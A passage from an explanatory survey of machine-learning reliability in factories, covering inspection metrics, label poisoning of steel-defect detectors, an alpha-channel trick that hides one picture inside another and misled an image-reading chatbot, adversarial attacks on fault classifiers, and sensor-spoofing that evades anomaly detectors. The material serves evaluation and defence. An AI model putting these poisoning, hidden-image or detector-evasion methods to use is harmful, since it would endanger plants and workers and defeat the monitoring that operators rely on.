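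A few points of AUROC can still matter a lot to a good system. On the imaginary line above, with the same bell curves, a fall in AUROC from 99.9% to 98.7% corresponds to a fall in detection from 98% to 80%.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether new lighting shifts all the scores together. Liang and Osorio Rivera compared good and defective parts within each lighting condition, so if a brighter lamp raised every score by the same amount, the ranking of the parts and the AUROC would stay the same. But a factory keeps its old threshold until someone changes it. On the imaginary line, raising all scores by one standard deviation would increase false rejects from about 100 to about 920 a day.

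The clearest evidence on lighting comes from the collection's hidden test images, which exist in one version with regular lighting and another with mixed lighting. The score here measures how completely a detector marks the defective areas while wrongly marking at most 5% of the defect-free pixels. Liang and Osorio Rivera list these results:

| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
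| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | 41.9% | 35.8% | 15% |
| EfficientAD | 40.0% | 25.3% | 37% |
| INP-Former, default setting | 34.5% | 28.5% | 18% |
| INP-Former, simplest setting | 37.1% | 34.0% | 9% |

PatchCore and EfficientAD perform almost equally under regular lighting, but when the lighting varies, EfficientAD's performance drops more than twice as much as PatchCore's. *SuperAD* (2025) cites a larger loss of 51.1% for another detector, MSFlow. A factory that chose between these models after testing them only under its own lamps would not know which one would still work if the lamps changed.

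Camera position matters too, and sometimes no model can make up for a bad one. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) describes a set of images taken with varying combinations of camera angle and lighting, and reports that some defects are visible only in certain combinations. One of its two tests includes only images in which a model could reliably find the defect. This makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but it leaves out the worst case, in which moving the camera makes the defect disappear from the picture.

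Changing the product can reduce a detector's accuracy more than changing the lamp. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a detector trained on one large collection of industrial products and tested it, without retraining, on two others, MVTec AD and VisA. It scored 69.2% on MVTec AD and 51.5%, barely better than chance, on VisA. After they retrained about 5% of the model on images of the new products, it reached 98.2% and 94.4%. This is an extreme case, since a new batch of steel with a shinier finish is a much smaller change than a new product.

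For smaller changes, Han and colleagues propose a correction that needs at most eight parts from the new batch that someone has confirmed are good. At each position in the image, their method finds how these good parts differ from one another and removes the same kinds of variation from later images. With eight parts, PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 rose from 68.7% to 83.6%. On photographs of aircraft engine blades, where the viewpoint also changes, it rose only from 64.1% to 66.3%.

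The method can't separate harmless variation from variation that would help reveal a defect, so it removes both. It sometimes made detectors slightly worse where conditions hadn't changed. Someone also has to know that conditions have changed and check the eight parts, which is easy to arrange after a planned change of lamps but harder when a lamp slowly fades.

### A model that passed its test and failed in production

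In electronics factories, inspection machines photograph and measure solder joints and flag any that fall outside set limits. An operator has to check every flagged joint, but most are fine. The industry calls these mistaken flags "false calls". A learned model can screen the flags before the operator checks them and dismiss those that are probably false.

Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested this idea on published production data in chronological order. Their targets, set in advance, were for the model to dismiss at least 40% of the false calls and let through at most 1% of the real defects.

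Pfab and Rothering first showed how misleading accuracy is. About 99% of the flagged joints were false calls, so a dummy program that dismissed every flag was right 99.2% of the time. It was more accurate than four of the five trained models, but it let every real defect through. Two of the four earlier studies they reviewed used accuracy as their main measure.

Choosing the threshold in hindsight was misleading in a different way. With such a threshold, the best model tested could have dismissed 92.5% of the false calls while staying within the limit on missed defects. With a threshold fixed beforehand, as a factory would need, the same model seems to have exceeded that limit in most of the ten runs.

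Two other models, both based on many decision trees, met the targets on average in the test. Pfab and Rothering had split the first half of the data at random into training and test sets, as is common practice. They then ran the two models on the second half, divided into five consecutive periods, to simulate use in a factory.

| Later period | Balanced random forest: defects let through | False calls dismissed | Random forest: defects let through | False calls dismissed |
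| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

From the first period on, both models let through at least five times as many defects as allowed. They still dismissed many false calls, so the system would have looked successful to the operator.

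The test did not reveal the decline because the data were split at random. Joints from the same weeks ended up in both the training and test sets, so the models were tested on conditions like those they had been trained on. But production changed over time, and some groups of similar joints appeared only in certain periods. Testing on the most recent data would have been more realistic. The study covers one dataset and models that use the machine's measurements rather than its images, so the decline may be smaller or larger in other factories.

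Pfab and Rothering also point out a problem with monitoring such a system. The factory finds out whether a joint was defective when the operator checks it, and the system is meant to avoid those checks. They suggest checking a random sample of the dismissed joints. Suppose the machine flags 10,000 joints, 100 of them defective, and the model dismisses 65% of the false calls but also 10% of the defects. There are then 10 defects among about 6,400 dismissed joints. An operator who rechecked 5% of the dismissed joints would have a 60% chance of finding no defects, even though the model lets through ten times as many as allowed.

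### Poisoned labels and hidden pictures

The errors described so far were unintentional. In *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), researchers in Norway and Finland trained a popular object detection model on images from a steel manufacturer and tested two ways an attacker could poison the training data, by altering either the images or the labels. The attacks aimed to make the model misjudge how critical a defect is, get its size wrong or miss it.

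False labels in less than 12% of the training data could make the model significantly misjudge both the size and the criticality of defects. Altered images had little effect, even when the researchers poisoned more than half of the samples in a class.

The difference probably arises because training pushes the model's output towards the label. If a deep crack is labelled minor, the model learns to classify such cracks as minor. If an image has an odd pattern but the correct label, the model may learn to ignore the pattern.

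Size errors matter because acceptance rules like those at Bosch depend on the size of a defect. Suppose an attacker halves the recorded size in 12% of the labels and the model learns the average. It then measures defects 6% too small, and a rule that allows marks of up to 28 pixels passes marks of almost 30. The attacker can cause a larger error by altering labels for only one type of defect. If that type makes up a quarter of the data, the same number of false labels affects nearly half of its examples, and the model measures those defects 24% too small.

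Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, tested an attack that hides one picture inside another. Some image files store a fourth number for each pixel, its transparency, in addition to the three colour values. A program that displays the image blends it with the background, which is often white. Many AI systems ignore the transparency and use only the colours. An attacker can therefore store a picture of a cat in the colour values and choose the transparency so that a person sees a screw thread:

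a = (1 − v) / (1 − h)

Here h is the brightness of the hidden picture at a pixel, v is the brightness a person should see, and a is the opacity. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and opacity from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). If the hidden pixel is dark (h = 0.2) and the person should see a lighter grey (v = 0.6), then a = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Blending the hidden pixel equally with white gives the intended brightness, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The trick works only where the hidden picture is at least as dark as the visible one.

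In a test of several image-reading chatbots, ChatGPT-4o described an altered picture of a screw as "a light-colored puppy". Jiang and colleagues also added altered pictures to the training data of a defect detector, eight for every two normal ones. This reduced the detector's average precision by 14.6%, compared with 15.2% for the gradient-sign attack from 2014 and 25.3% for another older method. The new attack did less damage than the two older ones, but it has the advantage that people can't see it. *A Multi-Dimensional Vision-Based System for External Thread Defect Detection* tested a similar attack, which caused both missed defects and false detections.

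Jiang and colleagues' defence compares the picture a person would see with the picture the model would get, and flags the file if the two differ. It missed 4.6% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the normal ones. A factory could probably do better by rejecting any file with transparent areas, because a photograph of a metal part doesn't need any transparency.

### Attackers and careless labellers

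These attacks are harder to carry out than putting a printed sticker on a road sign, because inspection cameras are inside factories and the attacker needs access to the training files or the live images. The employees or outside labelling company who write the labels have the best opportunity to poison them, along with anyone who can edit the files afterwards. Poisoning the labels takes little work. Bosch's seat model learned from 2,099 images, so poisoning 12% of them would mean changing about 250 labels. A supplier whose steel keeps failing inspection would have a motive, as would a disgruntled employee.

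The transparency attack seems less plausible in a real plant. An attacker who can replace four out of five training images controls the data almost completely, and could do more damage by changing a few hundred labels. An attacker who can swap live images before they reach the model may also be able to access the signal that opens the reject gate, which is a simpler target.

Factory labels can also be wrong without an attack. *Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set* (2023) explains that a surface defect and its background are often the same material and nearly the same colour, so there is no sharp edge to trace. Labellers draw the boundary in different places, and some mark every suspicious area as a defect. Models trained on these labels produce both false alarms and missed defects.

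Many random labelling mistakes cancel out, because some people draw the outline of a defect too large and others too small. Poisoned labels don't cancel out, because they all bias the model in the same direction. A labeller who always traces cracks tightly, or a training guide that describes a type of crack as harmless, can have much the same effect. These mistakes are probably far more common than attacks, because they don't require a motive or a break-in.

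People reviewing labels can miss most of the poisoned samples. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports a test in which 48 professionals from three labelling companies looked for poisoned samples from 16 different attacks. They caught most of the samples with flipped labels but missed 85% or more in some of the subtler attacks. Poisoned labels on steel defects may be even harder to spot, because a reviewer may take a crack labelled "minor" for an honest difference of opinion.

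Adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on altered inputs, doesn't correct a wrong label either. A plant could instead measure a random sample of the labelled defects under a microscope and compare the results with the recorded sizes. This would reveal a consistent bias whether it came from an attacker or a careless labeller.

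## Fault diagnosis and process control

Many losses start in the machines that make the parts, before an inspection camera judges the finished product. Factories and chemical plants record temperatures, pressures, flows and vibrations during production, and learned models search these readings for signs of trouble. These models' errors can go unnoticed for longer than an inspection camera's, because a person can check a rejected part by eye but can't tell from 52 columns of numbers whether a reactor is drifting towards a fault.

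### From sensor readings to an alarm

The model usually receives a window of readings, meaning the last few minutes or hours from every sensor. A fault classifier uses the window to name the state of the plant, such as "normal" or "sticking valve". An anomaly detector only scores how unusual the window is. Many detectors are autoencoders, which are networks that compress the readings and then rebuild them. An autoencoder trained only on normal data rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score:

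score = (1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a reading, x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value and n is the number of readings. An alarm sounds when the score passes a limit. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) uses a significance level of 1%, so about 1% of normal scores lie above the limit. A plant that takes readings every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, so it would have about five false alarms a day. A stricter level of 0.1% would cause about one every two days but would miss more faults.

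After a false alarm, a plant may stop to inspect a healthy machine or replace a good part, and after enough false alarms, operators may ignore a real one. A missed fault can ruin a batch, wreck equipment or release chemicals. A classifier can also detect a fault but misidentify it, which sends mechanics to the wrong part.

Other models predict how long a part will last. An early forecast leads to unnecessary maintenance, while a late one can lead to a breakdown. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a scoring rule for fuel cells that halves the score for every 5% that a forecast is late, but only for every 20% that it is early. In one demonstration, small changes to the readings reduced the model's R², a measure of fit in which 1 is perfect, from 0.995 to 0.484.

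Models can also help to control a process. A soft sensor estimates something that is slow to measure directly, such as the purity of a product, and a controller adjusts the plant until the estimate matches the target. If the true value is y, the estimate is wrong by e and the target is r, the controller settles where y + e = r, so:

y = r − e

If the target is 95% purity and the soft sensor reads 2 points too high, the controller keeps the displayed purity at 95% while the plant makes product that is only 93% pure.

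### Six attacks on a simulated plant

The standard test for fault diagnosis is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and makes two products from four reactants. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), the simulated faults include sudden changes in the feed, random fluctuations in the cooling water, sticking valves and a slow drift in the reaction.

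Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a version with 28 types of fault. They trained three networks to identify the fault from 32 consecutive readings of 52 sensor values, or 1,664 numbers covering about an hour and a half. They scaled each sensor by its standard deviation, so an attack of strength 0.015 changes a reading by at most 1.5% of that sensor's standard deviation, or 0.03 degrees for a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

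Even an attack this small caused many errors:

| Network | No attack | Random noise | Attack built on a substitute | One gradient step | Several gradient steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 89% | 89% | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| Gated recurrent network | 91% | 90% | 71% | 55% | 53% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 90% | 89% | 62% | 57% | 55% |

The substitute attack needs only a record of the model's inputs and outputs, yet it did almost as much damage to the first and third networks as the one-step attack, which uses full knowledge of the model. The other two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for a small change to the input that makes the network give a wrong answer, and had similar effects.

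These figures count both missed and misidentified faults as errors, so 60% accuracy doesn't mean that the network misses 40% of faults. For a plant that is unlikely to be attacked, random noise may matter more. At a strength of 0.06, noise alone cut the temporal convolutional network's accuracy to 55%, compared with 44% for the one-step attack, so slightly noisier sensors could cause most of the same loss in accuracy without an attacker.

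### What the defences cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried adversarial training and four other defences. A defensive autoencoder rebuilds the readings before they reach the classifier, which should remove small alterations. Quantisation rounds each reading to one of a few fixed values. Gradient regularisation penalises a network during training if small changes to its input change its output a lot. Defensive distillation trains a second network to copy the softened outputs of the first. The team also combined adversarial training with quantisation.

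The table shows the temporal convolutional network's accuracy. The first column gives its accuracy under harmless noise of strength 0.015, which is close to normal operation, and the others give its accuracy under attacks of strength 0.15.

| Defence | Harmless noise | One gradient step | Several gradient steps | Substitute | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 37% | 36% | 40% | 31% |
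| Adversarial training | 77% | 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| Autoencoder | 75% | 71% | 73% | 66% | 70% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 39% | 42% | 44% | 77% |
| Gradient regularisation | 79% | 30% | 32% | 44% | 22% |
| Distillation | 91% | 87% | 81% | 32% | 32% |
| Adversarial training and quantisation | 86% | 76% | 48% | 74% | 81% |

Only the autoencoder and adversarial training over a wide range of attack strengths protected the network against every attack, and each lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 77%. Adversarial training with only one-step attacks of strength 0.1 did not lower accuracy, but it left the network unprotected against strengths of 0.05 and 0.2, which an attacker could use instead.

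The broad version loses 13 points when there is no attack and gains 38 under the one-step attack. If all errors are equally harmful, it is the better choice only when the plant is under attack more than 13/(13 + 38), or about a quarter, of the time, and almost no plant is attacked that often. But an attacker would probably choose the moment when a wrong diagnosis does the most harm, so the broad version could still make sense for the few faults that can injure people.

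Gradient regularisation failed against the attacks, but under random noise of the same strength it kept accuracy at 78%, while the unprotected network fell to 47%. It might be a reasonable choice for a plant where worn sensors are a bigger concern than sabotage.

### Why distillation looks strong

Distillation has the best results in the table against both gradient attacks and some of the worst against the other two. The reason lies in how a network turns its raw scores z into probabilities:

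pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Pozdnyakov and colleagues set T, called the temperature, to 100 when training the second network. At that temperature, raw scores of 300 for the right fault and 100 for a wrong one give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Networks trained this way learn to produce very large raw scores. In use, T goes back to 1, and the same scores give odds of about 10⁸⁷ to 1 for the right fault. The loss is then so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. A gradient attack multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the reading doesn't change.

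The distilled network still makes errors on slightly altered readings, but its gradient no longer helps an attacker find them. An attacker can instead use the ordinary gradient of a substitute network, or a Carlini–Wagner attack, which usually works with the raw scores, and these don't flatten out. Even at a strength of 0.015, the substitute attack cut the distilled network's accuracy to 52%, below the undefended network's 62%.

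Under the one-step attack, the distilled network scored 87% at strengths of both 0.06 and 0.30. A network that really resisted an attack would normally do worse as the attack became five times stronger, so the constant score is a reason to doubt the network's resistance even without testing a second attack.

### Readings that have to agree

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker has already entered the plant's network, for example by attaching a device to it, and can change some of the readings on their way to the monitoring computer. Someone with that access may also be able to operate valves and pumps directly, and would then alter the readings to hide the sabotage. The paper cites the Stuxnet attack, which slowed nuclear centrifuges while reporting false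 readings.

The false readings also have to agree with each other. Suppose two meters measure the flow in the same pipe. Adding 5 litres a minute to one of them creates a contradiction, while adding 5 to both looks exactly like a larger flow. More generally, if the true state of the plant is s and the sensors measure z = Hs, an attacker who adds Hc produces:

z + Hc = H(s + c)

These are the correct readings for a plant in state s + c, so a check based on H can't detect the change. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes this condition for evading such checks. To meet it, an attacker must understand the plant and control every sensor that c affects.

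Erba and colleagues tested ways to hide attacks from detectors, using data from water distribution systems. Replaying old, normal readings is a classic method, but it triggered more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the replayed values didn't match the live ones. Attacks that imitated the learned relations between sensors needed control of far fewer readings. By changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors, the researchers cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 68% to 12%. They also carried out their attacks in real time on a working industrial testbed.

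Many attacks borrowed from image recognition ignore the limits on what readings a plant can produce. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023), in *AASI*, point out that a valve is either open or closed, so a simple rule can reject a reading in between. An alteration can also change the record of an attack so much that it describes normal operation, which does the plant no harm. The tests on the Tennessee Eastman process limited only the size of each change, so they probably overstate what an attacker could do to a plant that checks its readings against each other.

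Physical laws protect some systems from attack more than others. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes an attack that preserves linear relations between sensors. With the same limit on the size of the change, it scored 91.2 for efficacy on data from a water treatment plant and 25.6 on data from a water distribution plant. For power grids, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) finds that physical laws and the need for stealth weaken simple gradient attacks, but modified Carlini–Wagner attacks can still evade the standard check for bad data.

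Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, altered a single variable of the Tennessee Eastman process and succeeded nearly as often as the best gradient attack that altered all of them. Their target was a fault classifier, which has to assign the readings to a class even if they contradict each other. Partial replay failed against an anomaly detector, which checks for such contradictions, so a plant that runs both could catch some one-variable attacks on the classifier. Adversarial training against the one-variable attack also improved the classifiers' accuracy, whereas the broad version of that training lowered accuracy by 13 points.

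### Small changes over a long time

An attacker can evade a check by falsifying a sensor reading gradually, keeping each step within the check's tolerance. Suppose a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres gains half a cubic metre of water a minute, so its level rises by 5 centimetres a minute. If the attacker freezes the level reading, it immediately disagrees with the flow meters. But if the check tolerates a difference of 1 centimetre a minute, the attacker can take 0.9 centimetres off each minute's rise, and after an hour the reading is 54 centimetres too low.

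Adding up the differences between the measured and calculated levels would reveal a slow attack, but ordinary measurement errors add up too. If 2 cubic metres a minute flow in and the inflow meter is off by 1%, the calculated level is wrong by 12 centimetres after an hour. A slow attack and a badly calibrated meter can therefore look the same for a long time, even though a security team should handle the attack and a technician the meter.

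Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on manipulations including slow sensor drift, replayed readings and small setpoint changes that look like an operator made them. He applied them to recorded data from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. In the main tests, the disturbances stayed within each instrument's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not detect them. He allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings.

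On the simulator, the older statistical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time, while the neural networks detected only two of them at least 89% of the time. The methods did not reproduce these detection rates on the real plant's data, where the neural networks again had the lowest rates. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator still tended to rank high on the plant's data. A factory can therefore use a simulator to narrow its choice of detector, but it has to measure the detection rate on its own data.

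Blakely's attacker doesn't tune the disturbances to a particular detector, so a determined attacker could be more effective. However, Blakely changed recordings, so no controller or operator could react. In a running plant, a reaction might expose the attack or make it worse.

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) treats such an attack as a sequence of decisions. The attacker can influence each step only with a certain probability, and picks the action that makes the final goal easiest to reach later. To use invented numbers, if two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed 64% of the time, which is better than a direct attack that succeeds 50% of the time. The approach could apply to plants, which also move through states such as start-up, production and shutdown. But the paper is work in progress, its worked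 example is a car, and it provides no evidence about factories yet.

### Attacks in the training data

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from a plant's archive, which may contain abnormal data. Training treats everything in the archive as normal, so an attacker doesn't need to change a label, unlike in attacks that use poisoned labels to mislead an inspection camera. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added recorded attacks to normal training data from a water treatment testbed, in amounts from 1% to 10%, and then tested 11 detectors on clean data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and a perfect detector scores 1.

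| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss with contaminated data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

When randomly chosen attack readings made up 1% of the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's performance fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. This detector scores a new reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training point, so if the training data contain five similar attack readings, the distance is small and the attack passes as normal. Principal component analysis learns the main directions in which all the readings vary, and 1% of the data barely changes those directions.

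The test may exaggerate the weakness of some detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random for every detector except the recurrent autoencoder, so the added readings could come from the same attack as the test readings, only moments apart. An attacker planning a new kind of attack would have no such readings to add. The random split probably makes the nearest-neighbour detector look worse than it is, whereas in the study of solder joints a random split made models look better than they were.

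Contamination can also be accidental. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, event times that don't line up and careless merging of files. Similarly, if a pump ran with a worn bearing for a month before anyone noticed, a detector trained on that month's data learns to treat the worn bearing as normal.

One defence is to check training data against physical laws before using them. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tests such a check for water plants. The check rejects a batch if 1% or more of it breaks the rules. The paper also models an attacker who knows the rules and adjusts the poisoned readings to use only 95% of the allowed tolerance. A physical check would also fail to remove a month of data from a pump with a worn bearing, because a worn pump still obeys the laws of physics.

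### A loose bolt, a worn shaft and a magnet

Ordinary changes in production can also mislead these models. The Tennessee Eastman plant can make its two products in equal amounts or in a ratio of 90 to 10, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that flows, pressures and temperatures differ between these modes. A detector that treats both modes as one broad "normal" can miss faults, because a reading that signals a fault in one mode may be ordinary in the other.

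Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, studied physical changes to a fan in a working fibre factory in Greece. Their networks used vibration, speed, temperature and current to distinguish normal operation from three faults: a damaged bearing, an unbalanced impeller (the rotating part with the blades) and a cracked support. During planned stops, the team made five changes that could result from wear or careless maintenance. They call these attacks, but most factories would meet them as unforeseen conditions. The most accurate of the four networks responded as follows:

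| Change to the fan | Most common diagnosis | Share of diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned 15 degrees | Normal | 50% |
| Loose bolt in the motor base | Cracked support | 67% |
| New bearing on a worn shaft | Normal | 69% |
| Loose bearing cap | Damaged bearing | 61% |
| Magnet stuck to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89% |

The magnet scores worst on the team's measure of confusion because the network was most consistent there. But a magnet does unbalance the impeller, so a diagnosis of an unbalanced impeller is useful. A mechanic who looks for a damaged bearing will probably find the loose cap as well. The worn shaft led to a more serious error, since the network usually reported the badly fitted bearing as normal. Moving the sensor caused false alarms instead, with 36% of the diagnoses for a healthy fan being a cracked support, which could lead the factory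 to stop the fan unnecessarily.

Retraining helped a lot. The team kept most of the network, replaced its final stage with a random forest, and trained the forest on labelled examples of the real faults and the five changes. The new model was 96.5% accurate. This result comes from one fan and a single training run, and it doesn't show how the model would handle a change that wasn't in its training examples.

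## Robots working near people

A robot arm can kill someone without any error in its software, because it moves its load along its path whether or not a person is in the way. Factories have therefore long relied on equipment that stops the robot no matter what its program is doing. Many of the recorded deaths happened when a robot moved while someone was close to it to repair it, clean it or clear a jam. Learned models are now taking on the tasks of detecting where people are and choosing how the robot moves. Models that choose the motion complete almost all their tasks in familiar simulated scenes, but often fail at more than a third of them when the camera is moved.

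### Stops that don't depend on recognition

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes the classic protection as a fence around the robot with a gate that stops the arm when opened. Where parts have to pass in and out, a light curtain sends a row of beams across the gap, and the robot stops when anything interrupts a beam. Pressure mats and laser scanners can guard floor space in a similar way.

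None of these devices has to recognise a person. A light curtain reacts the same way to a worker, a trolley and a falling box. This causes some unnecessary stops, but no pattern on a jacket will prevent it from detecting the wearer, and its reaction doesn't depend on how the robot's program interprets the scene.

People sometimes have to go inside the fence. For repairs, they are supposed to cut the power and lock the switch off. To teach a robot new movements, they need the power on, so the robot moves at no more than 25 centimetres a second, and only while the worker holds a separate switch in its middle position.

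People and robots can also share a workspace without a fence. With a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm keeps its power but stands still while a person is in the zone, and any movement of the arm triggers an immediate stop. Other robots slow down as a person approaches and stop before the person can touch them. Some may touch people while moving, but only with too little force to injure them.

A learned model's effect on safety depends on its task. If it only chooses the robot's movements behind a working fence, its errors waste parts and time, but if it replaces the light curtain, anyone it fails to detect is unprotected. A factory might still want such a replacement, because a camera system that can tell a worker from a trolley would avoid many unnecessary stops. But the system could fail in the same ways as the vision models in cars.

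A model that chooses a robot's movements can also undermine protection that relies on knowing them in advance. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpieces and surroundings stay the same. It calls for a separate risk assessment even for identical robots in the same plant, because their paths, tools and surroundings may differ. If a model works out a new path from each image and instruction, the robot has no fixed path to assess. Engineers can instead assess limits on speed, reach and force, if a runtime monitor enforces them separately from the model. Those limits also have to suit the tool, because a gentle push that is harmless with a sponge can injure someone with a blade.

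### How much space a slow detection needs

If a robot is to stop before a person reaches it, the gap between them must cover everything that happens between the person's approach and the robot's standstill:

distance = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + d_s + m

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, d_s is its stopping distance, and m is a margin for measurement errors and for hands reaching ahead of the body. Engineers usually assume a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. The other values below are examples.

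| | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.6 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s, with 0.3 s for stopping | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot's travel at 1 m/s before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.14 m | 2.44 m |

An extra half-second of delay in the vision model more than doubles the distance the robot must keep from a person. Slowing the robot down makes up for only part of this, because most of the distance allows for the person moving toward the robot. At a quarter of the speed and with the same braking strength, a robot with the slower model would still need about 1.44 metres, more than it would need at full speed with the faster model.

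The distance between a robot and a person must allow for the robot's longest delay in reacting, not its average delay. If a camera takes ten images a second and the model misses a person in five images in a row, the robot reacts half a second late. As with altered road signs, an error in one image is likely to recur in the next, so a model that misses someone crouching behind a crate may keep missing them. In that case, no distance is large enough. Waiting for a second image to confirm a detection would reduce false alarms, but it would delay the reaction by a tenth of a second and add 26 centimetres to the distance needed.

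### Injuries and deaths

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching a national census for words such as "robot". In 78% of them, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. The records mention maintenance in 24 cases, and in at least 12 of those someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

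One such death occurred in 2016 at a car parts factory in Alabama. Four workers entered a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed a 20-year-old machine operator (US Department of Labor, 2023). The company had to pay more than $1.3 million in penalties. In June 2025, a temporary worker in Japan leaned in to check a welding line and died after a robot trapped the worker against a welding fixture (Shizuoka Labour Bureau, 2026).

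Less serious accidents follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Robots crushed or trapped people in 52% of them and collided with people in 36%. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and operation for 46%, but those during operation typically involved unusual tasks, such as removing an object without stopping the robot properly.

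Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 accidents as unsafe behaviour, but this doesn't mean that safer behaviour was the only way to prevent them. OSHA describes a case in which a worker walked into an operating robot's space and was pinned against a post, and lists inadequate guarding as a possible cause. The same accident can be attributed to a careless worker or to a missing barrier.

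Mobile robots tend to cause different injuries from stationary ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 severe accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots led mainly to finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots led mostly to broken legs and feet. A detector that finds whole people but overlooks a hand would therefore fail to prevent some of the worst injuries.

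The largest collection of robot-related injuries, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,076 claims of all severities. In 85% of them, the worker missed seven days of work or fewer. The median claim cost $532, but six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total. A fifth of the injuries were strains and similar injuries, caused for example by lifting robot parts rather than by a moving robot.

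Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, which Suresh and colleagues plausibly attribute in part to new safety standards. But they didn't count the robots or compare the trend with other factory injuries, so safer factories in general could also explain the fall. They put 76% of the claims under "collaborative" robots, but that category includes applications such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't measure the share of modern robots built to work beside people.

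None of these studies counts how often a learned model caused the injury, and Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, so we can't use the figures to judge how dangerous learned models are. The figures do show that a system that protects workers only during normal production leaves them exposed to much of the danger.

### The South Korean man and the box

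On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man in his forties and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, and the man, who worked for a company that installs industrial robots, had come to check whether it was working properly.

The first reports described a recognition error. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, police believed that the sensor had mistaken the worker for a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) repeated a news agency's report that the machine had "apparently failed to differentiate him from the boxes".

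Two days after the death, police gave a different account. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, said the machine wasn't an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second official, who spoke anonymously, said security video indicated that the man had approached the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box" (CBS News, *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, 2023).

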